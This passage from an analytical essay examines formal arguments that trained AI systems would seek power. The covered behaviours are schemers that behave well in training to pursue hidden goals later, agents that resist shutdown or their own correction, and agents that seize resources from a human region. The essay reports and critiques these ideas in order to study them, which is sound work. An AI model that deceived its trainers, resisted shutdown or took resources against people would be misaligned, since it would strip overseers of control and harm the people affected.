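where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. He counts desires as randomly sampled if our uncertainty about them meets three conditions. The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world, its distribution is symmetric around that value, and learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes others.

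Under these conditions, the agent is as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as B to A, because the difference between their expected utilities is distributed symmetrically around zero. This holds for any single decision, including one between protecting its own life and ending it. The best act must beat every rival, so no act in a single decision has more than an even chance of being the best.

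The robot's only door opens at random on the workshop or the library. When the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0, switching off is better than using the door in two of the six possible arrangements, worse in two, and equally good in two. Switching off did better in the earlier version of the example because its values, 10, 9 and 0, are not symmetric around their average.

Gallow does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. It appears when the agent has at least three options and its desires can take into account which act it performed. If the values D(W) follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of EU(A) is

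σ × √(the sum over all worlds of P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act has a certain outcome, σ/2 if it has four equally likely outcomes and σ/10 if it has a hundred. An act whose expected utility varies more across possible sets of desires is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. In the most extreme case, one act has a certain outcome and the other two each have a very large number of about equally likely outcomes. The agent would then choose the certain act nearly half the time and each of the others about a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that each of three acts has at least a 1/4 probability of being chosen, and that the minimum for n acts is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

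This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. If an agent is very unusual and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than destroying it. An agent that improves its own intelligence could also leave more to chance, because it wouldn't know what it would choose afterwards.

An agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose it can keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or let someone replace them at random and then choose between two other outcomes. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever outcome it now prefers. If it lets them be replaced, it expects its later choice to be no better than a coin toss by its present standards. If the value it now gives each outcome is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, it prefers to keep its desires about 71% of the time. Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental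 Convergence* (2025) disputes the general principle, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If one act leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice between two, the agent takes the second act two times out of three, by the same arithmetic as in the Pac-Man table. If the single outcome is shutdown, the bias favours staying on, so Gallow largely agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

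Gallow denies that a preference for having choices later amounts to a preference for survival, resources or power, although the two may coincide in particular decisions. Thorstad explains that one reason is that an agent may favour acts that leave some choice open without favouring whatever is most likely to preserve its options.

These results are much weaker than the convergence thesis. Gallow calls a means convergent if an agent with n options has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it, whereas Bostrom claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means. Even by the weaker standard, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. His figures also depend on how possible desires are weighted, and nobody trains systems by drawing desires at random. His paper therefore undermines the argument that random goals would make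 catastrophe the default outcome, but it doesn't show that trained systems will be indifferent to survival.

Clark (2026) replies in *The Veto Variable* that one can derive an incentive to avoid being overridden without any distribution over goals. Like Omohundro's, the derivation starts from the fact that an agent can't pursue its goal while switched off. It assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Clark concedes that the derivation gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't yield a prediction. The derivation also leaves a version of the weighting problem, because we still need to know how often training produces agents that fit its assumption.

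### The dispute over scheming

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out the general form of counting arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. The most detailed dispute over these arguments concerns scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later.

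Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes two versions of the argument. In the strict version, a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward by pretending. There are "more" schemers in this sense, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version, though he admits it isn't especially principled.

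Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They give a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that memorises its training examples can do anything on other inputs. There are far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by this argument training should produce networks that fail on new examples.

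Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has about 430 million digits. The researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet trained networks learn to generalise. They do so even though networks that generalise badly are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on new examples in a task where guessing would score 50%, while ordinary training produced one that scored 98.5%.

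Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't sample evenly from the functions that fit its data. They say both counting arguments rest on the principle of indifference, which they reject, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example is strong evidence against the strict argument. Functions that fit the data but add incorrectly outnumber those that add correctly by a factor with millions of digits. If sheer numbers determined the result, training would almost never find a function that adds correctly, but it routinely does.

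Some critics answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Many different settings can compute the same function, and simpler functions generally correspond to more settings, so counting settings should lead us to expect networks to generalise. One commenter on the essay said that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. If one description is ten bits shorter than another, the ten spare bits can take any values, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many complete settings. Someone who holds this view can accept that networks learn to add and still use a corrected counting argument to predict that most goals compatible with training are bad.

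Another commenter asked why the number of goals matters once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender replied that every argument of this kind needs some weighting, and that most goals come out misaligned under every reasonable weighting he could construct. This claim is much more substantial than the original count, but a reader who doesn't share his sense of what is reasonable has little basis for judging it. The sceptic objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out systems that already work, such as assistants that follow instructions in many languages after developers trained them to do so mostly in English.

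The strongest reply is that good test results are strong evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against scheming. A network that has memorised its 992 problems will probably fail on the next one, so testing can reveal the fault. A schemer would give the right answer in training and in any test it recognised as one. The same commenter who linked counting to simplicity accepted that the counting argument is negligible evidence if systems can't deceive in this way, and that deception takes extra computation, which should count somewhat against it.

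### What a majority is still worth

If somebody chose one of the six Pac-Man arrangements without telling us how, we could reasonably expect survival to be best, because it is best in most of them. The size of the majority also affects how strongly training must favour safe objectives before we can expect a safe one. If harmful objectives outnumber safe ones by a thousand to one, and training makes each safe objective a hundred times as likely as each harmful one, harmful objectives would still turn up about ten times as often.

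A small share of bad objectives could also be enough. If each trained system independently has a probability p of being dangerous, the probability that at least one of N systems is dangerous is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of N = 1,000 trained systems independently has a probability p = 0.001 of having a bad objective, the probability that at least one does is about 63%. The forecast that dangerous systems will exist is true if even one such system exists, so its defender doesn't have to show that most trained systems have bad objectives.

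The independence assumption matters because developers use similar data and methods, and they run many copies of the same model. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that today's methods produce schemers at all, but that if they do, they produce them regularly. Training a thousand systems with those methods would not raise the researcher's estimate of the chance of getting a schemer above 0.1%. Belrose and Pope's estimate is closer to this uncertainty about a method than to a known failure rate, so putting it into the formula would be a mistake.

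### Measuring the weights

Only observations of training can settle how often it produces each kind of objective. Researchers would need to sample the reward functions and training data that developers use, and run training many times on each from different random starting points. They would then test the trained systems in new situations where a safe objective and a harmful one lead to different actions, and replace the equal weights with the observed frequency of each.

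Langosco and colleagues did this on a small scale by training a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right. Both "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the original training, and counting the possible goals would not have shown which one the program would learn. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the program learned to collect it, so a minor change in the training data largely switched the program from one goal to the other.

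Measuring rare failures takes many training runs. If 300 independent runs produce no dangerous system, researchers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. No company can train its largest model that many times, so researchers would have to use smaller models and then argue that larger ones behave similarly. They would also need a way to tell whether a system that behaved well had recognised the test. Otherwise they would count dangerous systems that behaved well in order to pass as safe ones.

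## From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents and left extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for future work. Later papers drop the assumption that an agent is optimal for the reward function its developers wrote, but instead make assumptions about training that are also hard to verify.

### Retargetability

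Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes an input, which they call a parameter, and gives a probability for each outcome. The parameter is often a reward function, but it doesn't have to be. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if rearranging the parameter can redirect it from A to B. There are two versions of the definition:

- Simple retargetability: there is one permutation that always works. Whenever the procedure is more likely to choose from A than from B, applying the permutation to the parameter makes it more likely to choose from B.
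- Multiple retargetability: there are n permutations that each do this. The rearranged parameters must be ones the procedure could actually receive, and no two of them may coincide.

Let f(B | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses from B when its parameter is θ (theta). Theorem 3.6 states that if the procedure is retargetable through n permutations, then in every orbit

(number of θ with f(B | θ) > f(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of θ with f(B | θ) < f(A | θ))

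This is the counting rule from the Pac-Man example without the requirement that the agent be optimal.

Turner and Tadepalli apply it to the first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Let A contain only "down" and B the other four moves. Suppose the procedure picks the move with the highest immediate reward, and the rewards are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. "Down" gets the 5 in 24 of the 120 possible orders. Swapping the reward for "down" with the reward for any of the other four moves turns each of these orders into one that favours B. As in the Pac-Man table, the resulting orders are all different, so 4 × 24 = 96 orders favour B.

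The ratio is also at least four to one for a simple learning program that tries moves, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the one that seems best. This program isn't always optimal, since it may never try the best move.

### Retargetability without goals

A procedure that ignores the rewards and picks one of the five moves at random also qualifies as retargetable. The definition only restricts what happens under parameters that make the procedure more likely to choose from A than from B, and here there are none, because it chooses from B with probability 4/5 whatever the parameter is. A procedure that always jumps qualifies too, although it also ignores the rewards. A procedure that always goes down doesn't qualify, because no rearrangement changes its choice.

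Retargetability isn't evidence that a system has a goal. The theorem describes how a procedure's choices vary across its possible parameters, and some procedures that meet its conditions have no goal. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that always picks the lowest-value outcome survives in four of the six arrangements, just like an agent that picks the highest. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets the ghost catch Pac-Man only if the number is 1.

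This breadth helps in assessing one proposal for making AI safer, which is to build agents that accept any good enough outcome instead of looking for the best one. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover any procedure that decides using only the expected utilities of outcomes, so giving up strict maximisation isn't enough to avoid them. But if an agent that chooses at random also counts as tending to seek power, finding that tendency in a system is much less alarming.

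The four-to-one majority for the first move has no particular connection with power either. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it goes down. A procedure that compares the moves' immediate rewards still picks one of the other four under most arrangements of those rewards, so the player usually dies. An agent that chooses according to the outcome it eventually reaches usually goes down, because survival gives it access to many more outcomes. The result therefore depends on whether we rearrange the rewards for actions or for outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less concerning, though also less useful in practice.

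Turner and Tadepalli study outcomes by asking what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, since there are more places to be and more combinations of points and items. If 2,000 possible screens required staying and 2 million required leaving (invented figures), n would be 1,000. A procedure that picks a final screen at random and then makes whatever moves will produce it usually leaves the room. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. The example therefore assumes that the agent is competent enough to produce any screen it picks.

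### Stronger training methods

In reinforcement learning, retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Turner and Tadepalli consider training a video game player with a reward for each item it holds at the end, such as a key or a sword. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the first room. A reward for a sword in another room can't affect a player that never finds the sword, so no rearrangement of the rewards will get it to leave.

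A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the algorithm trains a player that stays in the first room for a key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make the player leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game in 2021, to be even more retargetable.

They speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, because part of what makes a method impressive is that developers can use it to train agents for many tasks. They also speculate that highly capable trained agents may optimise goals represented inside them, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. They predict that, if all this is true, advanced reinforcement learning will produce policies that tend to seek power under most reward functions. They explained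 in 2022 that this wasn't yet dangerous because trained agents couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay running against their designers' wishes.

The mathematics doesn't establish that capability and retargetability increase together, as this prediction requires. A better method might make it easier to redirect an agent from one task to another but harder to redirect it away from something developers reward in every task, such as stopping when asked. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power. They give the example of a robot mapmaker that prevents its own deactivation because its owners want it to. They also don't see how to apply their theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

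### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the objection that training shapes an agent's goals to reflect what developers want. They assume the agent learns a goal, which is a reward function that may differ from the training reward. This goal belongs to the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's actions optimal in all the states it visited during training. In the video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, this set includes both "get the coin" and "go right".

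The agent then enters a new state in which only one of its actions shuts it down. The new state and the "off" state never appeared in training, and the agent can't return to any state that did. Some of the states it can reach are recurrent, meaning that under some policy the agent is certain to keep returning to them. No rewards are negative.

In this model, the agent collects the reward for "off" only once, whereas in the model used by Turner and colleagues it collects that reward at every tick, for ever. Suppose that γ = 0.9, "off" has a reward of 5, and the agent can instead go to a room with a reward of 1 and stay there. Staying in the room is worth 9. Shutting down is worth 4.5 if the agent collects the reward once, but 45 if it keeps collecting it. If the two rewards were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutting down would be better only 5% of the time if the agent collected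 the reward for "off" once, compared with 50% if it kept collecting it.

The proof starts with a goal that makes shutdown optimal despite this disadvantage. Under this goal, "off" must have a higher reward than any recurrent state that the agent could visit more than once on average, after discounting later visits. If we swap the rewards of "off" and one such state, the agent does better by staying on, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also compatible with training.

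If there are n such recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour staying on, which is 90% if n is 9 and 99% if n is 99. To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This assumption is still a choice about how to weight goals, although training has made the set smaller.

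They list this among six simplifying assumptions that they would like future work to investigate. The others are that the agent learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that γ is high, and that the new situation doesn't lead back to any training state. Their proof no longer requires the agent to be optimal for the training reward, but it still requires the agent to act optimally for its learned goal in a situation it has never met.

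The swapped goal may not fit the training, because whether an action was optimal can depend on rewards in places the agent chose not to go. Suppose a robot always enters the workshop during training and never opens the basement door. Under its learned goal, it gets a reward of 1 at every step in the workshop. In the basement, it could switch off for a single reward of 5 or stay in a boiler room for a reward of 0. From the hall, the workshop is worth 9 and going down to switch off is worth about 4, so this goal fits the training. If we swap the rewards for "off" and the boiler room, going to the boiler room is worth 40.5. A robot with that goal would have gone to the basement during training, so the swapped goal doesn't fit. This problem doesn't arise in the proof if the robot couldn't have reached the new situation during training, for instance because its owner later moved it to another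 building.

A more serious weakness is that the model assigns each state's reward independently. Krakovna and Kramar use Ngo and colleagues' concept of a goal, which is defined in terms of internal representations of features that the agent favours or disfavours. The same feature can occur in old and new situations. A robot that learned to value stopping when someone asks would probably value it in another building too. The proof gives this goal no more weight than one that would have the robot value some arbitrary room in the new building as it had valued stopping. The network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples is evidence that training makes some such alternatives more likely than others.

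Krakovna and Kramar are still right that good behaviour in training can leave an agent's response to shutdown undetermined. If nobody interrupts a robot during training, "finish the job" and "finish the job unless someone stops you" fit its experience equally well. Their theorem doesn't show which the robot is more likely to learn.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they speak loosely when they imply that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals. Turner had argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimises. He was mainly thinking of policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In a simple version, after the model takes action a in state s, the algorithm changes its parameters by

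η × (reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises it fastest, η (eta) is a small step size, and the baseline is a typical reward. If the baseline is 0.5, a reward of 0.9 makes the action more likely and a reward of 0.2 makes it less likely. The reward only controls the direction and size of the adjustment. Nothing in the formula requires the finished model to represent the reward, let alone want it.

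For example, suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards arrive while the robot is handling rubbish, so training strengthens whatever makes it recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason why the robot would then seize the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

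One reply is that training selects systems that get high rewards, so it should favour systems that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it bins rubbish, wanting rubbish in the bin works as well as wanting the reward. This shows that training doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, but it doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce one. Another reply is that some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. Those proofs assume that the agent keeps exploring every action, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

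Critics object that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms and leaves out language models. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked an effect of pre-training. Pre-training exposes a language model to text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that the model has already learned. He now considers systems that pursue reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

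If Turner is right, a proof about optimal policies for a reward function doesn't describe the system that developers train with that function. His objection matters less for the theorem about retargetability. If the person with the button started rewarding the robot for watering plants instead, the robot would presumably learn to water plants, whether or not it had any concept of reward. A training process can therefore be retargetable even if the reward never becomes the system's goal.

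### Learned internal objectives

A trained system might optimise something other than its reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term "mesa-optimizer" (from the Greek for "below") for a trained model that itself searches for options that score highly on some objective. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and its criterion, such as expected reward, is the base objective. The model's own criterion is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, whereas any mesa-objective emerges from training.

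As in the coin game, two objectives can produce the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red, but that learns to reach red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it could still find its way around, but it would look for something red instead of going to the door as its trainers wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues classify a system as an optimiser based on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in because its designer searched for a shape that would do so. The cap itself doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, even though its behaviour, like any other, trivially maximises some utility function.

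After training, a mesa-optimiser's behaviour depends on its mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective. If the power-seeking theorems apply to a trained system, they therefore apply through a mesa-objective, which nobody has written down. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions in which training produces mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. They also considered it unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. If search isn't necessary, a system could consistently pursue a harmful objective without being an optimiser by their definition.

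Ngo and colleagues describe how training could reinforce a schemer's objective. A system that expects people to penalise bad behaviour would behave well during training, and the high rewards it received would strengthen whatever objective had led it to behave well.

### Turner's change of view

Turner defended the study of optimal policies in an online discussion with Richard Ngo. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and would require infinite computation. He compared such policies to a cheat sheet rather than a skill. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could still make useful predictions about AlphaStar, a program that plays it. Turner replied that someone studying how cows roll downhill can start with a spherical cow and then add realistic details. Ngo answered that some simplified models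 describe a fundamentally different phenomenon and can mislead researchers.

Turner later added a note saying he had been "very wrong to disagree" with Ngo. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He also added disclaimers about reward to the paper on optimal policies.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, went further. He blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers for the thousands of hours he had spent proving power-seeking theorems. He joked that writing two papers on irrelevant counting arguments had made him an expert on them. He found insufficient evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards large-scale tasks. But he explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, and he still worried about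 people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. These exclusions are important because developers now train models on long tasks with tools.

Turner still defends the mathematics. He thinks the results are informative about systems that choose actions for their consequences, such as how many diamonds or paperclips they will get. In his note to Ngo, he suggests the theorems are relevant to utility functions a system uses internally when it plans. He also thinks the paper with Tadepalli, unlike the earlier one, has a chance of applying to realistic agents. His change of view doesn't refute either paper's proofs, but it makes their relevance depend on whether training produces systems that choose actions for their consequences.

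*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory to formalise power and instrumental convergence. It considers agents with goals in the abstract and doesn't model how training produces them. The paper argues that results give limited support for instrumental convergence if they need substantial assumptions about the environment or the agent's final goals. It accepts that the thesis contains some truth but argues that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because the agent may have to choose between options that can't be ranked by power, such as a company's choice between buying a factory and buying a patent. The thesis is more useful for prediction if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

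### Checking a training run

Researchers could test whether a training process is retargetable by training several copies of a system with rearranged rewards. Turner has suggested doing this in the video game Minecraft. Each agent would be rewarded for ending up in a particular area within a million blocks of the start. If the training method is weak, the agents will wander near the start whatever their target. If it is strong, agents with many different targets should learn the same shortcuts, such as taming a horse or travelling through the Nether, a region where each block travelled covers eight in the ordinary world. To predict how a commercial system will behave, researchers would then have to repeat the test with reward functions its developers might use.

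Checking whether the system has a goal is harder. Researchers could block its usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. A robot that fetches coffee from the kitchen might look elsewhere when the kitchen is locked, or it might keep trying the door. Looking elsewhere would be evidence of a goal, although a large enough collection of habits could produce the same behaviour. Researchers would also need to examine the system's internal computations to find out whether it compares plans and whether it uses the same objective in unfamiliar situations.

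To apply Krakovna and Kramar's result, researchers would need to know whether training had included shutdown. If it had, the reward for shutdown could no longer be swapped with the reward for any other state. Developers can search their records for episodes in which someone interrupted the system, and add more if there are too few. Researchers would also need to check whether the new situation is unconnected to those in training. A coding assistant that moves from practice projects to a customer's files, for example, may use the same tools and receive the same kinds of instruction.

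The requirement that no reward is negative also matters. Developers sometimes subtract a small penalty at every step to encourage an agent to finish quickly. In the example where "off" gave a reward of 5 once and the room gave 1 at every tick, subtracting 2 from both rewards makes the room worth −9 and shutdown worth 2.7, so the agent should switch off. In Turner and colleagues' model, subtracting the same amount from every state's reward wouldn't change any choice, because "off" would also incur the penalty for ever. The relevant rewards are those in the system's learned goal, which developers can't simply read from the training code.

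Researchers would also have to find out how far ahead the system looks. If a room is ten ticks away and the agent can stay there, Krakovna and Kramar's proof applies to that room only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.82. An agent that cares only about its current task might have no reason to avoid being switched off afterwards. Researchers could offer the system a choice between a slightly better result now and a much better one in a later session, and see which it chooses.

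## From keeping options open to endangering people

A system that looks far ahead and prefers staying on to shutting down isn't necessarily a danger to anyone. To predict harm, we also need a reason to think that it would act against people to get what it wants. Thorstad separates three claims that the argument often runs together:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
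- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Consider software that books lorries for a freight company. A bigger budget would help it whether its goal was speed, reliability or low emissions, so the first claim is true here. But it may never seek a bigger budget, because it also has the goal of staying within its current one. Or it may ask for more money and accept the manager's refusal, in which case it pursues the goal without harming anyone. The third claim would require it to do something like seize the company's accounts and then everyone else's. In Thorstad's own example, he is glad of his salary but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also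 values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

The forecast that dangerous systems will exist doesn't depend on the third claim, since a single dangerous system would make it true. But the second claim isn't enough to support the forecast, since the freight software can pursue a bigger budget without harming anyone.

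Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support at most the second claim, and only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would make a harmful plan harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why a system would have such a plan. A tendency to seek POWER doesn't explain this either, because POWER measures how well an agent could do by its own standards. Thorstad notes that an agent might seek it to save the whales.

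### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the conflict over resources more directly. They divide the universe into regions, one of which could be where humans live. The agent has a separate utility function for each region, and it values the universe at

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where s₁ is the final state of region 1, and so on. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can be energy, matter, technology or anything else that makes more actions available. One region affects another only by adding to or using up the agent's resources.

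A "cheap lunch" is a strategy within one region in which every step returns at least the resources that went into it, and some step also produces new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later pay it back. (Strictly, the panels qualify only if a single step of the model lasts long enough to cover both.)

They prove three theorems about an agent that follows the best possible strategy:

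1. Suppose the agent doesn't care what state a region is in, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle. Then at least one optimal strategy produces new resources in that region.
2. Suppose also that those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy produces new resources in that region.
3. The second conclusion still holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

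For example, suppose the human region is worth between 0 and 100 to the agent. If the region's resources would allow a gain of 120 elsewhere, the agent should take them, even if this lowers the region's value from 100 to 0. If they would allow a gain of only 60, the third theorem doesn't apply, and the best choice depends on how much taking them would lower the region's value.

Producing resources in a region doesn't have to harm anyone who lives there. An agent that put one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy the conclusion of all three theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect worse from an agent that has no concern for people and is much more powerful than they are. They think it would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force would. They also argue that it would take the Earth's resources as well as the more plentiful energy in space, unless the Earth's resources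 were not worth the effort of taking. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, roughly 3 kilowatt-hours, and holds about ten times as much energy in plants and other living matter.

Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, but finds this unsurprising. He compares it to the way he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. People disagree about how an agent that does care about humans would behave, and only the third theorem covers that case.

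### The bit universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 1, 0 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The value of a region is the number of 1s in it, multiplied by a weight for how much the agent cares about that region.

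Suppose the human region has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3. If the agent burns a 1 in the human region, it loses 1. If it then uses the energy to create a 1 in the other region, it gains 3, for a net gain of 2. If we swap the weights, the same trade loses 2 and the reverse trade gains 2.

Now suppose that the human region starts with four 1s and the other region with four 0s.

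| Weights (human, other) | Best final state of the human region | Best final state of the other region | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | Rises from 4 to 12 |
| 3, 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 X X | Rises from 12 to 14 |

With the first pair of weights, the agent destroys everything in the human region. With the second, it leaves the human region untouched and improves the other region by burning two of its 0s to turn the remaining two into 1s. The third theorem applies only to the first case, because there the human region's energy raises the best possible value of the other region from 6 to 12, while the human region is worth at most 4. In the second case, the same energy would add only 2 to the other region, and the human region is worth up to 12. So whether the agent harms the human region depends on a weight that Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave unspecified.

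They argue that no weight would make the agent leave the human region alone. That isn't true in this example, but only because the region already consists entirely of 1s. If it contained two 0s, an agent with the second pair of weights would burn bits in the other region to turn both into 1s.

If each 0 is a meadow and each 1 is a warehouse, an agent that cared a great deal about the region would cover it with warehouses, which the people who live there might not want. A high weight on the region therefore protects them only if the agent also values the right things within it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it probably wouldn't, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences are independent of them. Thorstad replies that these claims go well beyond what Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove. Whether an agent's preferences are independent of ours depends on how people make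 it.

### Designers, morality and repairs

In the bit universe, Thorstad's objection about designers is that somebody has to give the agent its weights, and human designers would presumably give the human region a large one. A defender can answer that this is simple only because the weight is a number in a formula. The developers of a language model can't set its concern for people by entering a number. They have to train it, and good behaviour in training can fit more than one set of values. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on how training works and not on the theorem.

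Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to consider the reasons against doing so. Existing language models reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume that a far more capable system would lack moral understanding. Defenders can reply with his own distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation, since a confidence trickster knows that fraud is wrong but commits it anyway. They would still have to show that a system's moral defects were bad enough to lead it to disempower humanity. Showing that its morals were imperfect wouldn't be enough, since Thorstad says the same of his own.

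His remaining objection is that designers might easily fix the problem. They could cap the agent's utility, make the agent risk-averse or forbid certain kinds of act. They could also have it estimate the probability q that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic. The agent could then multiply the act's utility by q or q², or reject any act for which q is too low.

Some of these repairs work better than others when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent could seize a power grid, which is worth 100 to it and has a q of 0.1, or follow an ordinary plan worth 8 with a q of 1. If it multiplies the worth of each option by q, seizing the grid scores 10 and the ordinary plan scores 8, so it seizes the grid. If it multiplies by q² instead, seizing the grid scores only 1, and it follows the ordinary plan. But if the grid were worth 10,000 to the agent, seizing it would score 100 even with q²,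 and the agent would seize it again. Rejecting every act with a q below 0.5 would prevent the seizure however much the grid was worth. That rule needs accurate estimates of q, and an agent that compares a vast number of plans will probably overestimate q badly for some of them. Thorstad expects such replies, but notes that they take the argument far beyond the theorems.

Defenders can also argue that slightly wrong values are enough to make an agent dangerous when the stakes and its power are large enough. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, because its goals differ from the ones we would want it to have, but it does not seem dangerous. He thinks misalignment must be much more severe to support the argument. The agent might treat disempowering people as far less bad than it is. Or it might value some other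 goal so highly that an achievable amount of progress on it would outweigh the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

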